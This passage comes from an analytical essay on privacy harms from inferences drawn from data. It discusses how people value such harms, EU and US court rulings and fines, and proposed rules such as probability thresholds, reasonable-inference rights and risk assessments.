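Suppose an inference would cost someone $500 if an insurer drew it. If she thinks the chance of this is 1%, she will want $5 to cover the risk, but if the chance is really 20%, she should want $100. She could also demand too much because she fears a use that will never happen. A stated price is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum for the harm.

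Showing people an inference before asking them to rate it removes some of this ignorance. They then know what a model can conclude, but not who will use the conclusion or how much it will harm them. Even a fully informed seller may set a price that leaves out the harm to others, as Ana's $5 leaves out the harm to Beth.

The prices and ratings people give to inferred information are poor evidence of refused loans, higher premiums or lost jobs, but better evidence of distress and the dislike of being observed. A researcher can check whether a lender rejected an applicant, but has to rely largely on what the applicant says or does to learn how much she minds the lender knowing about her illness.

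Comparisons are also more reliable than absolute figures. People who tend to give high ratings will give them to both advertisers and AI companies, so the difference between the two ratings is still informative. In Lin's experiment, paying people made them share much more but largely preserved their ranking of the answers by sensitivity. A company that can't put a figure on the harm an inference does to its users could still use such rankings to decide which inferences to stop making first.

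The strongest argument for using valuations is that some decisions require them anyway. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) describes how a statistical agency could choose epsilon, the parameter of differential privacy. Each person gains welfare from accurate statistics and loses welfare in proportion to epsilon. The rate of loss depends on how much they care about privacy. The agency picks the epsilon with the highest total welfare. An agency that doesn't ask people how much they care still has to choose an epsilon, and its choice will imply some value for their privacy.

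A wide range of estimates can be enough to make a decision, as with the shop's decision about deleting its flags. If tracking the 10,000 shoppers would bring in only $5,000, the shop should not do it, whether their loss is $10,000 or $54,700. If tracking would bring in $30,000, the answer depends on whether the shoppers should have to pay for anonymity or the shop should have to pay them to give it up.

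Researchers can also test how much people's prices depend on what they know. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants give personal data to an AI system that bargains for them, and a leak of those data can cost them money. They state what they would pay for a label that guarantees no leak in a second round, then learn whether their data leaked in the first round and can change their price. If many change it substantially, their original prices were a poor guide to what they would want once they knew the facts.

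## How courts and regulators have valued the harm

A court that orders compensation has to set an amount, even when the harm is uncertain. Court decisions show which losses judges have counted and what evidence they wanted. The cases are a skewed sample, because people who never learn of an inference don't sue over it. Most also concern data that someone leaked or sent to the wrong person, but in the leading European case the claimant objected only to an inference.

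### An inferred political affinity

From 2017 Österreichische Post, an Austrian company that trades in addresses, collected information on the political leanings of Austria's population. An algorithm used social and demographic criteria to define "target group addresses", which the company sold to organisations for targeted advertising. The company inferred by statistical extrapolation that one man, a lawyer known in the case as UI, had a high affinity with a certain political party. He had not consented to this, and although the company never passed the inference on, he was offended at being linked with that party. He described great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure, and he sued for €1,000 and an order to stop.

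A Vienna court granted the order in July 2020 but refused compensation. An appeal court agreed, because Austrian law compensated hurt feelings only above a threshold of seriousness. Austria's Supreme Court let the order stand. According to the law firm CMS, the court classed the calculated affinity as sensitive data because it attributed a political opinion to him. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) when someone in UI's position is entitled to compensation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" from an infringement has a right to compensation.

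In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that an infringement of the GDPR does not by itself entitle someone to compensation. The claimant must also prove damage and a causal link between the two. The judges reasoned that the GDPR would not mention damage separately if every infringement counted as damage. They also contrasted compensation with complaints to a regulator and regulatory fines, which do not require proof that an individual suffered damage.

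But the CJEU also rejected the Austrian threshold. The GDPR contains no minimum level of seriousness and calls for a broad reading of "damage", and judges in different countries would have set the minimum at different levels. UI therefore had to show that his upset amounted to damage, but not that it was serious. The CJEU left the amount to national rules, provided that it covers all the actual damage, and added that full compensation does not require punitive damages.

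Under this reasoning, the damage does not depend on how probable the inference was, or on whether UI really supported the party. A company could owe as much for a wrong guess as for a correct one, because the damage is the effect on him. Since nobody outside the company had received the inference, his distress was all that remained to enter in the formula for expected harm. The judges gave no method for valuing it in money. A commentary in EU Law Live agrees with critics that the judges could have said much more about what non-material damage is.

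### Fear, annoyance and loss of control

Later rulings widened the range of feelings that can count as damage. In the CJEU's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), a bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to a former colleague of the applicant. The applicant feared that the former colleague would pass the information on within their industry, and felt humiliated that someone else knew his salary negotiations had failed. The CJEU held that fear and annoyance can be non-material damage if the claimant proves that he feels them because of the infringement. The company's degree of fault must not affect the compensation. A court may award very little for minor damage, and an apology may be enough where national law allows it.

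Loss of control has been more disputed as a form of damage. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which outsiders had used a Facebook search feature to match phone numbers with people's profiles. It held that losing control of one's data is damage in itself, even without fear or misuse, and suggested that about €100 would be reasonable compensation. Critics quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft said the ruling misread the EU cases, which in their view treat loss of control only as a possible cause of damage.

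In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the CJEU moved closer to the German position. A man had signed up for an optician's newsletter, asked to see the data held on him and claimed compensation when the company refused. The company said he did this systematically for money. The CJEU held that non-material damage includes loss of control over one's data, and even uncertainty about whether a company has processed it. The claimant must still have actually suffered from this, and he gets nothing if he handed over his data to create a claim.

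The sums that courts have named vary widely:

| Court | What happened | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darmstadt regional court, 2020 | The bank sent the salary message to the wrong man | €1,000 | Overturned on appeal |
| German Federal Court of Justice, 2024 | Outsiders matched phone numbers with Facebook profiles | About €100 | Suggested as a guide |
| EU General Court, January 2025 | A European Commission website sent a visitor's IP address to the United States | €400 | Appealed |
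| French appeal court | An employer traced an employee's replies to fake phishing emails | €5,000 | Overturned |
| EU General Court, October 2025 | The EU's anti-fraud office published details that identified a scientist | €50,000 | Awarded |

The French award failed because the appeal judges had assumed that the infringement "necessarily" caused harm, as Wery (2026) explains in *Violation du RGPD*. The €400 award was the first by an EU court for an unlawful data transfer, according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*.

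The scientist received 500 times the German figure, and the main difference was her evidence. Latham & Watkins, in *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*, report that her offer of a professorship was withdrawn in a decision that cited the anti-fraud office's allegations. She also had medical evidence of damage to her health. The court rejected her other claims about her career because she could not prove them. The law firm, which advises companies on how to resist such claims, notes that she sued an EU body under different rules.

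### Alerts that never left the files

In the United States, the most important ruling concerns false terrorist labels issued by the credit bureau TransUnion. The company compared people's first and last names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American businesses may not deal. If a name was the same or similar, TransUnion added a "potential match" alert to the person's credit file. Sergio Ramirez discovered his alert in 2011, when a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell him a car on credit and told him he was on a "terrorist list" (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists*, 2021).

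Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate. For a wilful breach, it allows each person between $100 and $1,000 without proof of loss, plus punitive damages. A jury awarded each person about $984 in statutory damages and $6,353 in punitive damages, or $60 million in total. An appeal court reduced the punitive damages, which lowered the total to $40 million.

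In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court then overturned the award for most of the group. It held, by five votes to four, that people can sue for damages in federal court only if they have suffered a "concrete" harm, even when Congress has given them a right to sue. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 people to businesses, and the majority compared this with defamation, which courts have long recognised as an injury. The company had not sent out the files of the other 6,332 during the period in question. The majority likened the alerts in those files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer, and held that these people had no standing to sue over the company's careless procedures.

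The 6,332 argued that they had faced a serious risk that their alerts would go out. The majority replied that a risk of harm can justify an order to stop, but doesn't justify damages if the harm never happens. Distress caused by the risk itself might have been an exception, but the group had not shown that most of its members knew about the alerts. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was so speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one.

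The case supplied better figures on the later use of an inference than almost any other source. TransUnion sent 1,853 of the 8,185 files, or 23%, to businesses over seven months. If a delivered alert did $5,000 of damage, a person whose file contained one faced an expected loss of about $1,130 over that period, which an insurer could price. The majority's answer is reasonable for the period the case covered, because by the time of the trial it was known which files had been sent, and nobody needed to estimate a probability. Charging TransUnion for risk to all 8,185 people as well as damage to the 1,853 would have counted some of the harm twice.

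That answer works only if someone knows where the inference went. In TransUnion v. Ramirez, the two sides agreed on how many reports were sent, but a shopper has no such record for a score that passes between data brokers. She may lose her case because she can't show that anyone received her score.

The ruling makes damages in federal court very unlikely for an inference that a company holds but never uses. If a shop concludes that Maria is ill and leaves the result in its database, she can show no concrete harm unless she finds out and suffers distress. If the shop acts on the inference, for instance by refusing her credit, the refusal is a harm even if the shop tells nobody why. State courts set their own rules on who can sue.

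UI was in much the same position as the 6,332 people, because Österreichische Post had not shared its inference about him with anyone else. Under EU law he could still receive compensation if he proved that his upset amounted to damage, but he could make that argument only because he had found out about the inference.

### Penalties without proof of individual loss

Regulators can act without finding a victim who lost something. The clearest examples involve Grindr, a location-based dating app for gay, bisexual, trans and queer people. Anyone who learns that a person uses it can infer something about that person's sexual orientation. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Administrative Fine Against Grindr LLC* (2021) ordered the company to pay 65 million kroner for passing users' data to advertising partners without a valid legal basis. Grindr lost its appeals, the last in 2025, and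 CMS reports that the fine stands.

The sharing went far beyond Grindr's direct partners. PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5m Grindr fine for data sharing violations* reports that one partner, MoPub, had 160 partners of its own, including AppNexus, which reserved the right to share information with 4,000 more.

AppNexus later became Xandr, which Microsoft bought in 2022. On 2 October 2026 the Norwegian authority fined Xandr 92 million kroner, about €8.5 million. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), while advertisers bid for space in the app, Xandr handled at least each user's advertising ID, their IP address and the fact that they used Grindr. The authority treated these as data about sexual orientation. Xandr had relied on Grindr to obtain users' consent, but that consent was invalid, and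 the authority held that Xandr should have checked it. In *Privacy win* (2026), the campaign group noyb, which worked on the original complaint, called the decision a valuable precedent.

The authority did not have to show that anyone had lost a job or been attacked. The GDPR requires regulators setting a fine to consider the damage people suffered, along with the gravity and length of the infringement, the company's negligence and any money it made. The maximum fine for serious infringements is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, reports that the authority used Xandr's own turnover, so the maximum was €20 million. A maximum based on Microsoft's turnover, which is more than $280 billion a year, would have exceeded $11 billion. The choice of company affected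 the maximum far more than any estimate of harm to Grindr's users could have.

The fine is therefore poor evidence of how much those users lost. It goes to the Norwegian state rather than to them. Rijo also reports that Xandr deleted records about its handling of Grindr data while it knew it was under investigation, which may make the consequences even harder to trace. Xandr can appeal to Norway's Privacy Appeals Board.

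The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken action over location data that reveal visits to clinics and churches, though usually without a fine. The agency can ban a practice as unfair if the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury" that people can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs, so it can act before anyone is harmed. In January 2024 a settlement with the FTC barred the data broker X-Mode, later called Outlogic, from selling data about visits to sensitive places. According to the FTC, X-Mode had agreed to supply a research company with lists of people in the Columbus, Ohio, area who had visited certain medical specialists and then a pharmacy. In December 2024 the agency announced similar terms for Gravy Analytics, which it accused of selling inferences about people's health, politics and religion drawn from their movements.

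Neither company paid a penalty, because the FTC generally can't fine a business for a first unfair practice. It can seek more than $50,000 for each later breach of an order. The cases therefore show which inferences the FTC considered dangerous, but not the value of the harm.

In 2023 a federal judge in Idaho dismissed the FTC's first complaint against another broker, Kochava, partly because location data reveal sensitive facts only through inferences, which are often wrong. Someone who visits a cancer clinic twice in a week may be a patient, a patient's relative or a drug company's sales representative. The judge allowed an amended complaint to proceed in 2024, after the FTC added allegations that Kochava sold detailed profiles tied to names and addresses.

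A weak inference can still do harm, as the shop's flags did in the earlier example, though the judge was right that a visit proves little by itself. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who became its chairman in 2025, raised a different objection in the Gravy case. He supported action against selling location data without consent, but argued that the FTC Act doesn't limit the inferences a company may draw from data it has lawfully acquired.

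### Four ways of setting the sum

The choice of valuation method can change the estimate of harm more than the facts do. Suppose a lender gives 1,000 applicants a low voice score and refuses 400 of them. Without the score, it would have refused only 200. Nobody can tell which 200 refusals the score caused. Each loan would have been worth $2,000 to the applicant, so the real loss is $400,000. Using the score saved the lender $150,000 in bad debts.

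| Method | Who receives money | Each receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of loss | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| Fixed sum of $500 | All 1,000 applicants | $500 | $500,000 |
| Loss of a chance | The 400 who were refused | $1,000 | $400,000 |
| The lender's gain | All 1,000 applicants | $150 | $150,000 |

To prove her loss, a claimant usually has to show that the score was more likely than not to have caused her refusal. Here the probability is exactly 50%, so her claim fails. If the lender had refused 450 people, the probability would have been 250 out of 450, or 56%, and all 450 could claim in full. A small change in the evidence would therefore take the lender from paying nothing to paying $900,000 for a loss of $500,000.

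*Loss of a chance.* A court can avoid that jump by multiplying the loss by the probability. English judges accepted this method in *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), where a theatre manager had wrongly deprived a contestant of an interview. She was one of 50 finalists for 12 acting jobs and received £100, although nobody could know whether she would have won a job. The method suits inferences well, which are usually probabilities already, and it gives the correct total in the example. But a court needs the lender's records to calculate the 50%, and courts in many countries limit the method to certain kinds of case.

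*Fixed amounts.* The American credit law doesn't require claimants to prove financial loss, but since the TransUnion ruling they must show concrete harm to sue in federal court. The amount awarded doesn't depend on how the inference affected the claimant. An applicant who got her loan despite the score would receive the same $500 as one who was refused because of it.

*The firm's gain.* A company's accounts may be easier to examine than its customers' losses, and taking away its gain removes the incentive to repeat the practice. However, the gain can be much smaller than the harm, as it is here. European regulators may consider the gain when they set fines, but compensation under the GDPR can cover only the claimant's own damage.

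A related method is to award people the fee they could have charged for permission. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the claimant sought this for more than four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent. At £750 each, the total would have been about £3 billion. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim because the claimant had not tried to prove what had happened to each person. Market prices would also be a poor guide to such a fee, as they were for the sisters Ana and Beth.

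### Citron and Solove on harm, and the fear of over-deterrence

The American law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue that courts overlook much of the damage. Their 2022 article *Privacy Harms* divides the harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Harm to autonomy includes manipulation, loss of control over one's data and being too afraid of observation to speak freely.

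UI claimed psychological harm, and on this account he could also have claimed harm to his autonomy. Ramirez suffered damage to his reputation and lost the chance to buy a car on credit. A court can use a list like this to notice a loss, but not to measure it. The types also overlap, so a judge who awarded separate sums for distress, loss of control and damage to a relationship might compensate the same harm three times.

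Citron and Solove also argue that many privacy harms are small for each person but large in total, because many companies cause them to many people. Their main proposal is that courts should require proof of harm when a claimant seeks compensation, but not when the purpose of the case is to deter companies from breaking the law. European law makes a similar distinction, using damages to compensate and fines to deter.

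Critics object that damages without proof of loss can deter too much, especially when one case covers thousands of people. An Illinois law allows $1,000 for each negligent misuse of a fingerprint or similar data, and $5,000 for each reckless one, without such proof. In 2023 the state's highest court held that a claim arises at every scan. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose staff scanned their fingerprints to see their pay records, estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each, for scans that may have caused them no loss. Such sums might lead a company to give up useful practices or pay to settle a weak claim. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to a single award for repeated scans.

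Even modest awards add up to large sums when many people are affected. After a cyberattack on Latvia's road traffic agency, Ineta Ziemele, a judge at the CJEU, said in a television interview that all 1.2 million victims were entitled to compensation for moral harm and did not have to wait for anyone to misuse their data. Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026) reports that she also doubted whether the state had the resources to deal with this. At the German figure of €100 each, compensation would total €120 million. Her remarks went further than her own court's rulings, which require each claimant to prove actual damage.

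Economists have a standard answer to the charge that an award larger than the loss must be excessive. If only some victims ever succeed in claiming, the award should be

award = harm / probability that the company has to pay

Suppose an inference does $100 of harm to each victim, and one victim in ten finds out and wins. An award of $1,000 makes the company pay an average of $100 per victim, which is the right amount to deter it. If half of the victims win, the same award costs the company $500 per victim, and the critics are right. Hidden inferences are probably closer to the first case than White Castle's scans were, because every worker knew she had used the scanner. But to apply the formula, a court would still need a figure for the harm and would have to guess how many victims never found out.

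## What uncertain inferences mean for data protection rules

Courts award compensation after the harm, and only to people who find out about it. Data protection rules apply earlier, when a company collects data or infers something from it, so lawmakers have to decide which inferences to restrict before anyone knows what they will lead to. European and American laws cover many inferences, but the main laws do not specify how probable an inference must be before the rules apply.

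### When an inference counts as personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information doesn't have to be true or come from the person. In the Nowak case (2017), an Irish trainee accountant wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The CJEU held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided they relate to someone through their content, purpose or effect. By that reasoning, a 17% chance of a medical condition becomes personal data about Maria once the shop attaches it to her account.

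The rights that come with this status suit facts better than probabilities. Maria can ask the shop to correct inaccurate data about her. But if she is healthy, that does not make the 17% inaccurate, because five out of six people with the same score are healthy too. She could get the shop to lower it by sending a doctor's letter, but that would disclose part of her medical history to the shop.

A 2014 CJEU ruling on Dutch residence permits also limits what people can challenge. The court held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not itself personal data, although the facts in it were. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt drew on such rulings and called inferences "economy class" personal data because people have so little control over them.

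The CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA ruling gave people somewhat more protection. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. The court held that calculating this probability is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that only the lender makes a decision. The GDPR allows automated decisions with serious effects only in limited circumstances, such as with explicit consent. Whether this rule covers a score depends on how much weight the lender gives it, regardless of the score's value or accuracy.

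### Ordinary data that reveal a sensitive trait

Under the GDPR, a company can process sensitive data only with explicit consent or under another listed exception. The CJEU's ruling in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) greatly widened what counts as sensitive data. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including their partner's name, for publication online. A partner's name is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* explains that the court therefore applied the stricter rules to any data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

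The deduction in that case was close to certain, but the court has since applied the rule to less certain ones. In a 2023 case about Meta's tracking of visits to other websites, it held that data can be sensitive whatever the company's intention and even if what they reveal is wrong, according to Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive Data Under the CJEU's Spotlight*. In the Lindenapotheke case of 2024, customers had ordered non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy. Some may have been buying for a relative, but the court treated the orders as health data because it was enough that the medicines were probably for the customer. It did not say how probable this had to be.

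Taken literally, the rule covers even the weakest inferences. The shop's flag raises a customer's estimated chance of having the condition from 2% to 17%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.9%. Both results are information about her health, so every basket in the shop could count as health data. A court could exclude the weakest inferences, but it would need a way to identify them.

### The inference test for anonymous data

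The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company that wants to publish or sell a dataset has a strong reason to call it anonymous. In Opinion 05/2014, the EU's data protection authorities judged anonymisation techniques by whether someone could single out a person in the dataset, link two records about the same person, or infer something about a person. They defined inference as the possibility of deducing an attribute from other attributes "with significant probability", but gave no figure for "significant".

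A publisher therefore can't tell whether the shop's data would pass. The same flag can give a 17% chance, which might not be significant, or a 71% chance, which probably would be, depending on whether the observer knows the customer's age. The authorities also rated whether inference was still a risk with common techniques. They answered "yes" for grouping people with similar characteristics and "may not" for differential privacy, but gave no probability for either.

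A strict reading would also rule out useful statistics. A table showing that 60% of people with the condition buy certain products, compared with 6% of other people, identifies nobody. But someone who knows what Maria buys can use the table to infer whether she is likely to have the condition. The authorities partly avoided this problem by saying that if a dataset fails one of the tests, the risk of identification needs a closer look. The publisher would then be checking whether someone can find a person's record, but the table exposes Maria without anyone finding hers.

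### American laws that name inferences

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but several states mention inferences in their privacy laws. California's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws "to create a profile about a consumer", reflecting traits such as preferences, behaviour and intelligence. In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion concluding that consumers have a right to see the inferences a business has generated about them, even if the business drew those inferences from public records that do not themselves count as personal information. The business can keep its algorithm secret as long as it discloses the inferences.

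Bonta's answer depends on what the business does with the inference. A shop that works out a customer's full postcode only to deliver a parcel has not profiled her, but it has if it uses the postcode to estimate her income. The right to see an inference also goes further than the right to delete it, because California's deletion right covers information collected "from" the consumer, and a business can argue that a score it calculated did not come from her.

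Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company derives from other data, including "inferred" data produced by algorithms. Guidance from the state's attorney general gives the example of a retailer's pregnancy prediction score. A record of toiletry purchases is not normally health data, but a conclusion about the shopper's health drawn from those purchases is. The law therefore avoids the difficulty that C-184/20 created, because ordinary purchases become health data only when a company uses them to draw such a conclusion.

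Colorado's privacy rules have a separate category of "sensitive data inferences", which generally require consent. For adults, a company doesn't need consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company deletes the inference within 24 hours without sharing it. These conditions limit later uses of the inference without requiring anyone to predict them.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

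The European Commission came close to reversing the rulings on indirect disclosure. In late 2025 it was preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* (2025), a leaked draft limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a trait. Saying "I am Muslim" would still have been sensitive, but visits to a health clinic or a political website would not have been. The political affinity that Österreichische Post calculated for UI would also have lost its special protection, though it would still have been personal data.

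The Commission removed this change before it published the proposal on 19 November 2025. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The published proposal still contained another change that would have affected inferences. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would no longer have counted as personal data for a company without the means to identify the people, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Suppose the shop sends its flags to an advertising firm under code numbers. The firm can't tell who customer 4471 is, but it can still show an advertisement for a treatment on her phone. Under the proposal, the firm could have argued that the GDPR did not apply to anything it inferred about her. IAPP's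 *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that the Commission said it was taking account of a September 2025 CJEU ruling on when pseudonymised data are personal.

Member states rejected the new definition. A compromise text of 20 February 2026 deleted it, and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, left it out of the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, though the German objections he describes concern cookies.

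The Council would also let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", and would allow some use of sensitive data in training, with safeguards. Under the Commission's version, sensitive data could remain in an AI system if removing them would take disproportionate effort. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that this would weaken protection for "both explicit and inferred sensitive data". Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes an earlier Council draft that excluded anything people had typed into prompts from this exception and required companies to guard against any other use of sensitive data they could not remove.

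These provisions deal mainly with records that remain in a system. A model can infer Maria's illness from her shopping without having seen any sensitive record about her, so removing such records would not prevent the inference.

Parliament has yet to agree its own position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal. According to Tar's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft report from June would delete several of the proposed relaxations of the GDPR. Members then proposed many changes, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) grades more than 1,000 of them by their effect on privacy. The centre-right European People's Party scored worst, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left had clearly positive scores. noyb campaigns against the package, but its grades show how divided Parliament is. Rudl expects Parliament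 to agree its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the current definition and the CJEU's rulings continue to apply.

### Solove's argument against consent and lists

Solove argues that two of the main tools of privacy law, consent and lists of sensitive data, do not work against inferences. He borrows the term "inference economy" from Solow-Niederman, a law professor who used it in a 2022 article to describe organisations using data to learn more about both the people who supplied it and others. She argued that privacy law is built around the relationship between a company and the people whose data it collects, and so leaves out the other people to whom the company later applies what it has learned. Maria, who took no part in the medical study, is one of those people.

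In discussing consent, Solove calls the idea that Target's shoppers controlled their data "a complete farce". They thought they were telling the company that they bought soap and lotion, but they were also revealing that they were pregnant.

The Target example supports a narrower conclusion, that consent at the time of collection can't cover inferences nobody has thought of yet. A company can still seek consent later, when it decides to draw one. Target built its pregnancy score deliberately, so it could have asked shoppers for permission before calculating it. Solove also overstates the role of consent in Europe when he writes that the GDPR requires people to opt in. Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, and the GDPR restricts new uses of data already collected, whichever ground a company relies on.

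Later consent also has problems. A company with 200 predictive models might have to send each customer 200 requests, and people would soon stop reading them. Consent also does little for people exposed by someone else's data. Even if the women who gave Target their due dates had agreed to everything, the company would still have learned how to recognise other pregnant shoppers. Solove is therefore right that consent can't be the main protection, but it can be useful for an inference that a company draws openly about its own customers.

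Solove argues that if ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts, it becomes nearly impossible to decide which data belong on a list of sensitive data. He cites an overview of 327 studies that inferred traits such as health, religion and income. Some of the evidence is weaker than he suggests. He writes that researchers correctly inferred political party 85% of the time and race 95% of the time from Facebook likes, but those figures are AUC scores reported by Kosinski and colleagues, not the share of people the model classified correctly.

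Weak inferences make the problem with lists worse, however. If only a few kinds of data revealed someone's health, lawmakers could add them to the list. Because almost every kind reveals a little about it, lawmakers have no obvious point at which to stop adding them.

Washington's approach avoids this problem by applying the list to the conclusions a company draws and leaving most of the raw data alone. A company knows which scores it calculates, so it doesn't have to guess what its data might reveal to somebody else. But a lender's model might lower the credit scores of people who buy unscented lotion because their income often drops a few months later. The model never labels anyone as pregnant, so the list wouldn't apply, but pregnant women would still pay more for loans. That example supports Solove's broader view that the law should focus on what companies do with data.

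### What a probability threshold would catch

Most of the main proposals for regulating inferences require somebody to supply a number, but not the same one:

| Remedy | Number needed | In the shopping example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | Probability before and after the inference | 2% and 17% |
| Right to reasonable inferences | How often the inference is right | 17% of flags |
| Rules based on harm and risk | Expected harm | $3,540 to $21,240, if an insurer has a 5% to 30% chance of buying the flags |
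| Risk assessment | Rough likelihood and severity | "Possible" and "moderate", perhaps |
| Ban on a particular use | None | Whether the insurer used the flag |

A probability threshold would fill the gap left by Opinion 05/2014 and the CJEU. The law might treat an inference as sensitive once its probability passes 50%, or once that probability rises by a certain amount. The next table applies five such rules to the shop's customers. The last column covers an observer who learns only that a customer is in the age group where 20% of people have the condition.

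| Threshold | Purchases (2% to 17%) | Purchases when age is known (20% to 71%) | Age alone (2% to 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 50% | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Probability above 10% | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Rise of at least 25 percentage points | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Probability at least five times the baseline | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Odds at least five times the baseline | Caught | Caught | Caught |

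Age raises the probability more than the purchases do on all of these measures. So any of these rules strict enough to cover the increase from 2% to 17% would also classify a customer's age as health data. A more lenient rule would not cover the flag, and an insurer could still charge flagged customers more.

Companies could also stay below a threshold by splitting the evidence. Suppose two firms each sell a clue that triples the odds of the condition. Neither clue reaches a fivefold limit, but if the clues are independent, a buyer who combines them multiplies the odds by nine. A threshold could also miss false inferences altogether. TransUnion's alerts barely changed the justified probability that Sergio Ramirez was a terrorist, yet he still couldn't buy a car on credit.

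A fixed number can work in a narrower setting. The European Medicines Agency has recommended a maximum risk of 9% that someone could re-identify a patient in a published clinical report, which is roughly the chance of picking the right person from 11 who look the same in the data. The agency deals with one kind of document and can specify what an attacker is likely to know. A regulator could set similar limits for hospital statistics or school records, but a single limit for every inference about everyone would have the problems in the table.

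### Asking whether an inference is reasonable

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences. It would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and affect important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the result.

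This approach can treat the same flag differently in different settings. A 17% chance of illness is a poor reason to refuse someone a job, however carefully the shop calculated it, but may be a good reason to offer them a free check-up. The right would also have covered TransUnion's alerts, because matching first and last names is an unreliable way to identify a terrorist.

If the rules require inferences to be "reasonable", a company can interpret that word in any way its lawyers are willing to defend. Reliability is also hard to check without collecting people's true diagnoses or beliefs. And an accurate inference can do the most damage, for example when it reveals someone's sexual orientation to a hostile employer.

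Wachter and Mittelstadt can answer the last objection, since their test covers whether an inference is acceptable as well as whether it is accurate. Courts apply reasonableness standards in many other areas, and their decisions gradually clarify those standards. But courts can only do this if people bring cases, and people who never learn of an inference won't challenge it. The proposal would therefore depend on companies disclosing their high-risk inferences or on regulators inspecting them.

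### Rules based on harm and risk

In an earlier article, *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove proposed replacing lists of sensitive data with protections proportionate to harm and risk. Under this approach, the flags would need little protection inside a hospital that uses them to offer tests, but much more if the shop planned to sell them to an insurer. It would also cover the lender whose model penalises pregnant women without labelling them as pregnant, because the rules would depend on the effect on their loans.

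A rule based on expected harm would depend on the chance that the shop sells its flags, which is the hardest number to obtain and one the shop has an incentive to underestimate. A company might also not learn that it had broken the rule until a court rejected its estimate years later.

Solove could reply that lists of sensitive data already contain a crude estimate of harm. A law that protects religion more strictly than income implies that exposing someone's religion does more damage, whatever anyone does with the information. After C-184/20, what the list covers is not very predictable either. Lawmakers could also decide in advance who bears the uncertainty. For example, if a company can't show that the harm is likely to be small, the law could require it to delete the inference or keep it from outsiders. That would give the shop a reason to find better evidence, but it would also discourage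 uses whose benefits are as hard to prove as their harms.

### Assessing risks before anything happens

Risk assessments don't require such strong evidence. The GDPR requires one before any processing likely to create a high risk for people, including large-scale use of sensitive data. California's regulations, which took effect in January 2026, also require businesses to assess certain kinds of inference. For example, an employer must carry out an assessment if it systematically observes its staff and uses software to infer their health or performance at work.

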